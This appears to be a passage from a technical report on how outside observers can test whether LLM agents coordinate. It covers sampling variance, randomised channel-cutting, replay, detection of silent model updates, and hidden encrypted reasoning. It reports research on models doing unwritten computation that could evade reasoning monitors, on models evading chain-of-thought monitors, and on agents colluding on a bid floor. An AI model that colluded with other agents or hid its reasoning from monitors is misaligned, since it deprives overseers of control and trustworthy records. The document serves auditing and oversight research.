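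Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, tested free-running replies from nine hosted models at a requested temperature of zero. Average character-level similarity between repeats ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, with GPT-4.1 at 0.617. The exact values deserve some caution because nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would make 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400. Some models may also have ignored the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support it, yet OpenRouter, the gateway Zhou used, accepts such requests without an error.

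The results are compatible because they apply to different degrees of control. Someone who controls the weights, software, hardware, batching and seed can reproduce a reply exactly, but an API caller controls at most the seed and some of the settings, and should expect replies to vary.

Sampling randomness affects an agent's actions less than its wording. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 19 tasks ten times each, at temperature 1, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. Across the 1,140 runs, average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the arguments passed to the tools. Fewer than 5 per cent of final replies matched exactly. When two runs diverged, 60 per cent of the time they did so within the first two steps.

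These figures are a useful baseline for comparing two agents. Copies of one model that have never communicated tend to call the same tools in the same order, so a match in tool order is weak evidence of coordination. Long passages of identical text are harder to attribute to shared weights, although both agents may have copied them from the same source.

### How one difference spreads through a group

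When agents talk to each other, variation in one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026), in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, staged a dialogue between a warrior and a blacksmith, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. The dialogue was identical in every run if the software reloaded the model before each call. When the model stayed in memory between calls, identical runs diverged by the second turn. Switching to another type of GPU had the same effect, although the scene still ended in the same broad category.

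In a larger group, a difference can reach everyone quickly. If one agent writes an altered message, and each affected agent then affects one more every hour, the number of affected agents doubles hourly and could reach all fifty members of a society within six hours. From then on, every message in that society depends partly on the same early chance alteration.

The proper unit of analysis is therefore the whole group run, not the message. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much difference this makes. If each of k runs yields m messages, and ρ is the correlation between messages in the same run, the effective number of independent observations is

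n_eff = k·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten runs of 1,000 messages each and a correlation of 0.1 between messages in the same run, the 10,000 messages carry about as much information as 99 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many messages from the same runs would raise that only to about 100. Alisch and colleagues account for this by treating each world as one data point when they test the effect of first messages.

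Treating each run as one observation shows how uncertain the results are. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) rebuilds a published game in which 24 agents settle on one of two letters as a shared name. Each version of the game took about 4,000 model calls but produced only 20 outcomes, one per run. In the baseline, 35 per cent of runs settled on the first letter, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 18 to 57 per cent, so the result could easily have come from a fair coin. Only a very large effect stood out. When the prompt was worded as if the model were a player instead of an outside observer, all 20 runs settled on the first letter. Downes, Milletich and Hirst ask researchers to report the number of times they repeat a simulation and the unit over which they measure variation.

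### Cutting a channel at random

The strongest experiment available to an API caller is to randomly assign each run to one of two conditions. In one, the suspected channel works normally. In the other, the caller blocks the channel or scrambles it, for instance by replacing each message with one of similar length and format from an unrelated run. Every run starts with fresh agents, and the caller chooses the outcome to compare in advance.

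Randomly assigning whether the channel works deals with the explanations that observation alone cannot exclude. Shared weights, hidden instructions and sampling randomness affect both conditions, and none of them depends on the assignment. If joint action is more common when the channel works, by more than chance can explain, the channel caused the difference. Scrambling messages is usually better than blocking them, because a missing message also shortens the prompt and may itself change how an agent behaves.

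The conditions should alternate over time, because a provider could change the model between batches of runs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning agents, limits this problem by running the methods it compares on the same day.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that agents take a joint action, such as all choosing the same supplier, in 50 per cent of runs with the channel scrambled and 60 per cent with it working. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the caller needs

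n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

runs in each condition. A common variant of the formula gives 388, so about 390 per condition, or 780 in total, is a sensible plan. A rise from 50 to 55 per cent would take about 1,560 per condition, while a rise from 50 to 90 per cent would take fewer than 20. Abrahamsson and colleagues needed only 50 runs per condition because making the agents' store private eliminated joint success.

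Large simulations take too long to repeat that many times. At 70 hours per world, 780 repetitions of the fifty-agent society would take more than six years if run one after another, so a test for a modest effect needs a short task. Alisch and colleagues removed some of the communication platforms, but they ran only one world for each arrangement, which leaves no way to measure how much each arrangement varies from run to run.

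A positive result doesn't show whether the agents intended to coordinate. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the effect may be too small to detect with the number of runs, or the agents may have switched to another route that the caller didn't block.

### Replaying a single episode

Sometimes the evidence is one incident, and the question is whether a particular message caused it. A caller who saved the agents' prompts and tool results can return to that point, change the message and let the run continue. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, sets out a method for doing this with a single agent. A run is a series of states, actions and results:

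τ = [s₀, (a₁,o₁), (a₂,o₂), …, (aₙ,oₙ), y]

At step k, the model samples action aₖ from a distribution that depends on state sₖ, and the tool returns result oₖ. The run ends with outcome y. An investigator can resample an action, substitute a chosen one, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model, then rerun the steps that follow.

Because the continuation is random, repeating it many times gives a distribution of outcomes, such as a refund in 30 of 100 continuations. The caller still cannot tell what would have happened in the original run if only the message had been different. That would require keeping every other random influence the same, and the caller has no record of them. A fixed seed would not fully solve this, because once the text changes, the same random numbers apply to different probabilities.

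Replay can also identify the wrong step as the cause. Suppose an agent greets a customer, decides with even odds to grant an improper refund, and then issues it. Redrawing the greeting prevents the refund half the time, but only because the later decision is redrawn too. Shah picks the latest step at which redrawing changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. Here that is the decision, since redrawing the final step changes nothing. He has checked the method on artificial cases with known answers, and his demonstrations use simulated tools.

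To test a channel, the investigator would replace the text an agent read from it and compare the resulting continuations with ones that keep the original text. All of these continuations share one history, so a hundred of them provide good evidence about that episode but are not a substitute for a hundred separate group runs.

Alisch and colleagues restarted one world, a whole society of agents, from its saved end state after swapping the memories and conversation histories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but not their personas. In an unaltered continuation, Leonard's long-standing partner Mary sent him 574 messages in 24 hours. After the swap, Mary sent Leonard none and sent 30 to Jacquelynn, who now had his memories. The relationship seems to have followed the memories, but each version ran only once. In the ten main worlds, sustained dyads lapsed in about 19 per cent of hours, so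 it would take several continuations of each version to show how often Mary would have stopped writing to Leonard without the swap.

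## Testing which model an API is serving

Running both conditions close together in time protects an experiment from a provider's updates, but an observer often has only a record that covers a period that includes an update. The two agents in the earlier example, which never interact, might each pick high over low with probability 0.9 under one version of their model and 0.1 under the next. This time the provider switches versions only once, and an observer who doesn't know about the update pools equal amounts of data from both versions.

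The agents agree in 82 per cent of rounds. Each picks high half the time overall, so the observer would expect unconnected agents to agree in only 50 per cent. The overall correlation between their choices is 0.64, and their mutual information is again about 0.32 bits overall but zero within either version. Within a version the agents still agree in 82 per cent of rounds, but that is the rate expected by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Pooling the data therefore leaves the agreement rate unchanged but lowers the rate the observer expects by chance from 82 to 50 per cent.

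If a share w of the rounds comes from the first version, and the two versions pick high with probabilities p₁ and p₂, pooling creates a covariance of

cov(A,B) = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)²

In the example, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16, and dividing it by the variance of each agent's choices, 0.25, gives the correlation of 0.64. Because the formula squares the difference between versions, small updates create little correlation. If one version picked high 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, the correlation would be only about 0.01.

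Splitting the record at the update removes the false link, but a misplaced split can leave some of it. If the update came after round 500 of 1,000 and the observer splits the record at round 550, a correlation of 0.37 remains in the first 550 rounds.

The false link also depends on both agents changing version together. If the provider picks a version at random for each request, independently of the others, the agents' choices stay independent. But Cai and colleagues raise the possibility that a provider reroutes requests to a less busy model when its servers are under heavy load. Both agents would then switch to the same substitute during busy hours, and the false link would return.

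### What a model name guarantees

Observers can sort the data by the model name in each reply. Some names refer to a *snapshot*, which is one fixed version of a model, but others are *aliases*, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine companies that serve their own models document these names. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a name that callers can pin to a snapshot, and only two publish a list of the snapshots that their aliases currently stand for.

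Providers disclose that the model behind an alias can change. Google's documentation, as Abraham and Bucknall quote it, says that an auto-updated Gemini alias "always points to the latest stable model", and Anthropic's says that its aliases "update over time". DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases in nineteen months. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. Anthropic's names have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, but its documentation describes them as fixed. Abraham and Bucknall nevertheless give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage.

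A snapshot name should at least fix the weights, but the provider can still change the system prompt, safety classifiers, computing budget or routing. None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to verify that a reply came from the named model, and none discloses in its replies which route a request took. One name can therefore cover several models or differently configured servers. Faults can also create such differences. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks.

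Companies that host other developers' models can also redirect requests to a different model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It announced the change in its public changelog, but a program that kept sending the old name would have continued to run without an error. Groq's documentation describes a similar policy of redirecting requests for old Llama models to newer ones.

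### Testing replies against the weights

A caller who has the advertised model's weights can check whether the API's replies come from that model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that uses only the text the API returns to catch a provider that bills for one model but answers some requests with a cheaper one.

Testing is difficult because honest providers serve the same model in different ways. They choose their own temperatures, cut off unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add default system prompts, often without documenting any of it. The null hypothesis is therefore that the advertised model produced the replies under some legitimate set-up. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis because it covers many distributions instead of one.

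The auditor first runs the advertised model over each reply and records how improbable each token was, measured as its *surprisal* sₜ, the negative logarithm of its probability. The score for a reply compares the total surprisal with what the model would produce on average at temperature T:

z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal at position t. A reply that the advertised model generated at temperature T should score near zero and seldom above 3. Another model's reply may contain tokens that are very improbable under the advertised model, which raises the score.

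The auditor doesn't know the provider's real temperature, so they try every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, and choosing the temperature this way removes most of that shift. Replies from a substitute model remain as outliers. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3.

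To decide how many such replies are too many, Mei and colleagues generated replies on their own hardware under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups. For each set-up they found a count that honest batches exceed at most 5 per cent of the time, and used the largest count as the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 for batches of 200 replies. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, an honest batch would contain only about 0.3 such replies, so nearly all of the threshold allows for honest variation and for scores that are not quite normal.

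They tried the test on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, two open-weight models that many companies serve through the OpenRouter gateway. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent across 26 *endpoints* (one company's service for one model) that they classed as ordinary and honest. They classified the endpoints using the companies' documentation and a short probe. If they wrongly classed an endpoint as honest and the test also missed its model substitution, that miss would have counted as a correct result.

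The detection test mixed replies from real substitute models with locally generated replies from the advertised one. When a tenth of requests went to the substitute, a batch of 200 replies was enough to detect it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. The median detection rate was 99 per cent. One such audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges.

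The test was worst at detecting Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the advertised Qwen model and so the substitute most like a routine update. With replies of up to 30 tokens, it detected the older model 33 per cent of the time when one company served it and 42 per cent when the developer did. With replies of up to 400 tokens at default settings, the detection rates were 69 per cent and zero. Even with 400 replies and a quarter of requests going to the developer's deployment, the rate was only 7 per cent. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a provider has not mixed in the previous version. Mei and colleagues did not test substitution rates above 25 per cent. When an update replaces every reply, the temperature alignment might hide part of the difference.

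An alarm is also ambiguous, because an honest setting that the auditor failed to anticipate can look like a different model. One Qwen endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt set off the test in 79 per cent of batches of short replies and 99 per cent of batches of longer replies. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition and presence penalties from the list of legitimate set-ups, the Qwen developer's own endpoint triggered false alarms 27 per cent of the time on short replies.

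### Asking a stricter question

Early work on changing models compared their scores on tasks. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou evaluated two releases each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several months apart, and found that performance rose on some tasks and fell on others. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin instead compared the API's replies directly with replies from a reference copy of the model. Cai and colleagues later found that this test did no better than chance when a fifth of the replies came from a *quantised* copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save money.

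In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) collect one API reply to each of 100 prompts and generate 100 replies to each prompt on a reference copy of the model. They score every reply by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its tokens appear, then rank the API's reply to each prompt against the 100 reference replies. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a standard statistical test checks whether the ranks are spread evenly. Each prompt goes to the API only once and looks like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider would struggle to detect the audit and switch to the real model for it.

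For copies of three models quantised to 4 bits, the test's average detection rate over all levels of substitution, from none to complete, was between 39 and 64 per cent. For 8-bit copies it was between 5 and 13 per cent, little better than the 5 per cent false-alarm rate the test allows. Among live services, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B at two companies in 96 and 99 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent when the researchers ran the same model themselves on a different type of GPU.

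In Mei and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, both older tests missed every case of 10 per cent substitution on short replies. The comparison is not quite even, because they adapted the older tests and recalibrated them to tolerate the whole range of legitimate set-ups. Zhu and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the provider's settings, and test whether the replies match that exact set-up.

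The stricter question often suits a study of coordination better. A provider that halves the temperature is still honestly serving the advertised model, and API-TAIL is designed to ignore the difference. But if an agent's choice depends on a single token, halving the temperature would raise a 90 per cent preference for the high option to about 99 per cent. If the temperature changes for two agents on the same day, that gives their behaviour a common cause.

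### Closed models and unidentified changes

These tests all require the weights of the advertised model. The main GPT, Claude and Gemini models are closed, so an outsider can compare a reply only with earlier replies under the same name. The outsider can tell that something changed, but not which model is now answering.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) look for changes in simple features of the text. They asked five OpenAI models, four of them since retired, for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and compared the distributions of measures such as word count, sentiment and vocabulary. Word count alone worked better than most of the elaborate measures. With samples of 22,000 texts, it always detected a 3-percentage-point difference in the share written by a second model, and usually detected a 2-point difference. The method works on any API, but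 each comparison needs thousands of replies, so a caller cannot date a change precisely.

Chauvin and colleagues need far fewer replies because they choose their prompts carefully. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first word. For a few prompts, which they call *border inputs*, two words are so nearly tied that numerical noise lets either one appear. Even a slight change in the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the words appears. The caller finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each. At every check, the caller then sends five of these border inputs, three times each. If its two words are equally likely, a border input gives the same word all three times in a quarter of checks even when the model hasn't changed, so the method averages over the five prompts.

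They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints changed. One change was Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model, which the changelog confirmed. For the others, the method gave the date of the change but no explanation. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the caller couldn't see the first word produced. The method needs a temperature setting that some reasoning models don't accept. These limits make it hard to use on many of the closed models that people choose for agents.

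| Test | Needs the weights? | API replies per check | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Yes | 200 | Could some honest set-up of this model have written these replies? |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | 100 | Do these replies match one exact set-up? |
| Chauvin and colleagues | No | 15 | Has anything changed since the baseline? |
| Dima and colleagues | No | Thousands | Has the style of the text changed? |

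The size and direction of a change in a model's output can mislead an observer about its cause. Dima and colleagues had a Llama model write book reviews, then added a line to its instructions telling it to ignore the statement that it was the "brightest and happiest" model ever. Their test easily detected the change, but the reviews became less positive on average. An observer who saw only the reviews would probably have guessed the opposite instruction.

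An observer can narrow down which model an alias points to by comparing its replies with those from dated snapshots. If the replies match those from one snapshot and differ from those from another, the alias probably points to the first. This test relies on the provider's label for the snapshot, and it cannot identify a version that the provider never offered under a separate name.

Changes are common enough to affect ordinary studies. Eight changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports a similar rate of around two changes per endpoint per year at each of two hosting companies, Fireworks and Lambda. Its data come from hourly checks of log-probabilities at 189 endpoints over more than four months. At 2.4 changes a year, a month-long experiment on one endpoint has about an 18 per cent chance of spanning a change. Chauvin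 and colleagues monitored only cheap endpoints, so the rate for expensive closed models may be quite different.

### Control prompts and paired runs

An observer studying coordination seldom needs to identify the model, as long as they know when its behaviour changed. The most direct way to detect a change is to run isolated copies of the agent alongside the ones under study, with the same task and no way to communicate with anyone. In the opening example, suppose the caller runs ten isolated copies a day and labels each day by whether more than half of them pick high. This would mislabel at most about one day in 600. The caller can then measure dependence separately for the two groups of days. Ten copies would miss a subtle change in how often agents pick high, but such a change also creates little false correlation.

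These controls have to run throughout the experiment. If a provider switches models for an hour when its servers are busy, a control sent every midnight will miss it. Fixed test prompts, such as border inputs, are also useful because they can reveal changes that the task does not. The task copies matter more because they measure the behaviour that could be mistaken for coordination.

A bystander can also run controls by guessing which model the agents use and buying access to it. If the control replies change on the same day as the agents' public behaviour, a model update is a plausible common cause. The terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine companies either explicitly restrict benchmarking or have clauses against competing products that could plausibly cover benchmarking.

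Back-to-back pairs of runs, one with the channel working and one with it scrambled as described earlier, protect a comparison even when the controls miss a change of model. The result can still mislead if the old and new models respond differently to the channel. If the channel raises joint action by 20 percentage points under one model and has no effect under the other, a study split evenly between them would find an average effect of 10 points, which is wrong for both. Plotting each pair's difference by date, next to the control results, would show the shift.

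### Attestation by secure hardware

A provider could prove which model it ran by using a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor that protects the programs and data inside it from outside interference. The environment can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, of what it has loaded. A caller could then compare the fingerprint of the model's weights in the attestation with a published one. NVIDIA offers this technology on its Hopper and Blackwell chips.

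Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows Llama-3-8B on a single H100 GPU. When the server handled one request at a time, output fell by about 15 per cent, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a provider works, output fell by less than 3 per cent, but the wait for the first token rose by 16 per cent, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. The modest loss of output is encouraging, but the model was small. The largest models run on many GPUs, and the protection would have to cover the links between them.

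A developer could provide attestation without publishing its weights. A fingerprint would let callers confirm that the weights have not changed since the day before, which would often be enough for an observer trying to rule out an update. Each reply would need its own attestation, since a provider could otherwise attest one server and route requests to another. The attestation would also have to cover the serving software and sampling settings, and outsiders would need to be able to inspect that software to know what was being attested. Callers would then be trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

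The main obstacle to model attestation is adoption. The closest thing Abraham and Bucknall found in use was at Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each deployed model by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. A caller can record the hash and request the same version later, but still has to trust Replicate to run the model that matches it. Even full attestation would not rule out other common causes of similar behavior between agents, such as a shared hidden instruction.

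## Reasoning and stored context that the API does not return

An observer who knows exactly which model is answering still can't see most of what goes into a reply. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers, often at many times the length of the answer. The main commercial providers charge for this text but don't show it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one call to OpenAI's o4-mini in which 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens were hidden reasoning. If an agent considers what a rival will do, it probably does so in this hidden text.

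### What the providers return

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that callers can see the number of reasoning tokens and request a summary, but cannot see the reasoning itself. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a setting that returns a summary and another that returns an empty field, which is the default on newer Claude models. No setting returns the raw text. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the API returns only the final output by default, and that each reasoning step has an optional summary, which may be empty.

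A summary that doesn't mention other agents is weak evidence that the model didn't think about them. Anthropic has a different model write the summaries and says that they preserve the key ideas, but one sentence about a rival among thousands of tokens on delivery costs might not count as a key idea. Summaries are also sometimes missing, which a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes as known and expected behaviour for o3, particularly when a request includes tools, as most agents' requests do. A caller can't rely on asking the agent to explain itself in its reply either, since several current Claude models may refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning.

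### State that carries over between calls

All three companies also send the caller an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The caller's program stores this copy and returns it with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model. Current Claude models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while some older ones keep only the reasoning from the current turn. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a setting that gives some models any available reasoning from earlier turns. Google's *Thought signatures* asks callers to send the encrypted reasoning back. A caller can therefore store an agent's plan from an early round on disk for weeks, and return it for the model to use, without being able to read it.

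The provider may also shorten the history of a long conversation, which is called compaction. OpenAI can replace earlier turns with an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning." It describes this item as opaque. A caller who saved the original messages can still read them, but cannot tell what information from them the item preserves.

OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers. It saves each response for 30 days unless the caller turns this off. A later request can continue from a saved response by giving its identifier and sending only the latest message, so someone who captured that request alone would miss the earlier conversation. The 30-day limit does not apply to responses that the caller attaches to a *conversation object*, a longer-lived record with its own identifier. An investigator who asks for the records two months after an incident might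 find that the ordinary saved responses are gone.

Two copies of a model can therefore receive the same visible prompt and behave differently, because they carry different histories in their hidden state.

### Auditing hidden tokens

Researchers have started to audit hidden reasoning from outside, but mainly to check whether providers charge for reasoning that never took place. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a system involving the provider, the user and an auditor whom both trust.

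The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and uses the auditor's choice of software to convert each token and each block into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It joins each token's embedding to that of its block to make a fingerprint, and computes a short code, or hash, from each fingerprint. It hashes those codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single code remains. Giving this final code to the auditor commits the provider to one list of tokens. If the user questions the bill, the auditor requests a random sample of fingerprints and the codes needed to recompute the final code. A mismatch suggests that the provider has misreported the tokens.

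A dishonest provider could pad the list with fake tokens before committing to it. To catch this, the system uses two small classifiers to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. In tests on reasoning from the open model DeepSeek-R1, the system detected up to 94.7 per cent of inflated counts. When only a tenth of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1 per cent.

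CoIn requires the provider's cooperation throughout. The final code can show that the provider has not changed its list, but not that the model wrote the list. Wang and colleagues object that cryptographic checks offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process.

During an audit, Wang and colleagues' method, PALACE, needs only the ordinary reply and token count from the provider. They train small language models to predict the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer, and flag a reply if the reported count is too far from the prediction. However, the provider must first release examples with their full reasoning for training. In one of their better settings, 63.81 per cent of predictions fell within 33 per cent of the true length, their threshold for a correct prediction.

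The two audits were not designed to detect coordination and would not be much use for it. A plan to share contracts with a rival is relevant to a bid, so it would pass CoIn's relevance check. In the o4-mini call, PALACE's tolerance would cover any prediction from about 1,760 to 3,490 tokens, so several hundred tokens about another agent could go unnoticed.

### What a token count reveals

A token count says how much an agent wrote, not what it wrote about. Suppose an agent's reasoning about a bid averages 2,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 600, and that thinking about a rival adds 200 on average. The evidence from a count of L tokens is the likelihood ratio

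LR(L) = p(L | rival considered) / p(L | rival not considered)

If both distributions are normal with the same spread, the likelihood ratio at 2,200 tokens is about 1.06. An observer who started at even odds would raise their probability only to 51 per cent.

About 140 replies to prompts that mention a rival and 140 to prompts that don't would usually be enough to detect a 200-token difference in average reasoning length. But this would show only that mentioning a rival led to more reasoning. A competitive bidder also has reason to think about rivals, and working out how to beat one may take as many tokens as working out how to cooperate with it.

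A successful arrangement between agents might shorten their reasoning. An agent that worked out a plan in round 3 and still has that reasoning in its context could follow the plan in round 40 with almost no new reasoning.

An observer who controls the prompt can learn somewhat more. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green found that a prompt can be designed so that the length of the reasoning and the response time leak information about the reasoning's content. His finding does not cover counts recorded during an agent's normal work, which were not produced under such a prompt.

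### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Access to the full reasoning text would help a great deal, but even that text may be incomplete. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested whether models can do useful work that leaves no readable trace. They asked models to answer without written reasoning and compared accuracy with and without irrelevant filler text before the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it could not contain steps toward any particular answer.

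They checked whether accuracy improved with filler, whether the improvement depended on which filler they used, and whether different models benefited from different fillers. A difference between models would suggest that the benefit comes from how a particular model represents the filler internally, not from what the filler means.

All three held, though not for every model or task. With a filler of counting numbers, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on four-digit multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 11 percentage points on the arithmetic. Some of the 13 models gained little or nothing, and GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either task. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the arithmetic, but the researchers could not insert the filler themselves through its API, and they warn that selection effects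 may have influenced that figure.

Baherwani and colleagues also gave two models a system prompt, hidden from the user, that told them to withhold the answer to a multiplication whenever the correct answer met a certain arithmetic condition. To obey, the models had to check the condition without writing anything down. On the easiest of three conditions, filler raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 33.5 to 44.5 per cent with no loss of accuracy on the other multiplications. It made no significant difference on the two harder conditions. Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from zero to 98.8 per cent on the easiest condition, but the model got many more of the other multiplications wrong.

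These experiments show a capability on artificial tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that filler would help a model evade a monitor in realistic cases. The gains are much smaller than those from written reasoning. In one setting, accuracy improved even when the researchers prevented the model from using the filler to process the question, so extra computation about the question cannot explain the whole effect.

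The result matters most for coordination when the hidden step is simple. An agent following a price floor only has to compare a number with the floor, and it could plausibly do so without writing the comparison down. Negotiating and adjusting a scheme over many rounds would be much harder without writing anything. Models can also write misleading reasoning on purpose. OpenAI reports that its Astra-class models could evade its monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers told them to, but OpenAI has seen no evidence that they hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Activation probes might detect some unwritten computation, but callers cannot run them inside a closed model.

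### Two bidders that never go below 10

Two firms each send an agent to bid for a series of delivery contracts, and the lower bid wins. Each contract costs either firm 6 to carry out, so competing agents should sometimes bid less than 10, but neither agent ever does.

One explanation is that both system prompts contain the hidden instruction "never bid below 10", perhaps because the firms bought the same bidding software. The other is that the agents agreed on a floor of 10 in early rounds, before the observer's records begin, and each kept it in its stored context.

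Suppose that without a floor each agent would independently pick a price p of 8, 9, 11 or 12, with equal probability. With the floor, its bid is

b = max(10, p)

Each agent then bids 10 half the time, 11 a quarter of the time and 12 a quarter of the time. Both bid 10 in a quarter of rounds. These figures are the same whether the floor comes from an instruction or an agreement, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations after n rounds is

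LR = 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1

A million more rounds would leave it at 1. The two explanations are observationally equivalent.

The two agents' bids are also independent of each other, because the floor never moves. A test for dependence would therefore find none, even if the agents were colluding. Records of the first rounds would help, because a sudden end to bids below 10 would be consistent with an agreement. But the software's supplier could also have added the instruction at that point.

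Someone who controls one or both agents can change the conditions and see whether the floor survives.

| Change | Predicted if both have the instruction | Predicted if they keep an agreement in context |
|---|---|---|
| Clear both agents' contexts | The floor stays | Some first bids fall below 10 |
| Replace one agent with one that bids as low as 8 | The other stays at 10 or above | The other may start to bid below 10 |
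| Offer one unusually large contract | Both stay at 10 or above | One may undercut the other |

*Clearing the context* gives the sharpest contrast. Without a floor, a fresh agent would open at 8 or 9 half the time, so ten fresh copies would all open at 10 or above only once in 1,024 attempts. Only first bids count, because a fresh agent could pick up the floor again by seeing its partner repeatedly bid 10.

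To tell whether the floor comes from an agreement between the agents or an instruction from the operator, the caller has to clear all saved conversations, encrypted reasoning, compacted history and any notes the agents keep in files. If the agreement is still in a shared file, the floor will stay and look like the result of an instruction. But if the operator put the instruction in the first message of the conversation instead of the system prompt, clearing the context would remove it, and the floor would disappear as if the agents had agreed on it.

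Removing only the message that might contain the agreement has become harder. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if a caller changes anything before a block of encrypted reasoning. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. Anthropic introduced it to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. A caller can choose to drop the affected reasoning instead of getting an error, but the test then removes both the message and the reasoning that followed it. The same problem affects replay experiments that swap one message in a saved history.

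Replacing one agent tests whether the other's minimum bid depends on its partner. If the remaining agent starts to bid below 10 after losing several contracts, an agreement is a reasonable explanation, but so is an instruction such as "never bid below 10 unless a competitor does". If it holds at 10, it may be following an instruction never to bid below 10, or it may be keeping to an agreement because it hasn't seen the rival's bids.

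The replacement must also start without the old agent's memory, or the test changes less than it seems to. Even if the replacement is deliberately given the old transcript, it may not be able to use the reasoning in it, because encrypted reasoning from some Claude models can be read only by certain other models, or only from the account that created it or linked accounts.

*Changing the stakes* tests whether the floor responds to self-interest. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both agents always bid exactly 10 and each wins half the contracts, for an average profit of 2 per round. An agent that bids just under 10 wins for certain and earns almost 4, but the agreement then collapses and future profits fall to zero. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to each round relative to the one before. For a single contract k times the usual size, undercutting pays if

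2k > 2δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the immediate gain and the right side is the value of the profits lost later. With δ = 0.9, undercutting is profitable when the contract is more than nine times the usual size. Agents that keep an agreement out of self-interest should break it at that point, while agents following a plain instruction should not. This test is the least reliable of the three because language models do not consistently maximise profit. An agent might honour an agreement at a loss, or ignore an instruction when the contract is large enough.

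A third possible explanation is that the shared model tends to produce round numbers. Fresh agents would then keep the floor without any instruction or agreement. Running the same visible prompt on a different model would help test this, but the floor would also disappear if it came from an instruction added by the first model's provider.

Asking the agents about their instructions cannot replace these tests. Green found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would invent plausible system prompts when he pushed them to reveal one, although he concluded that they had no system prompt when he used the API.

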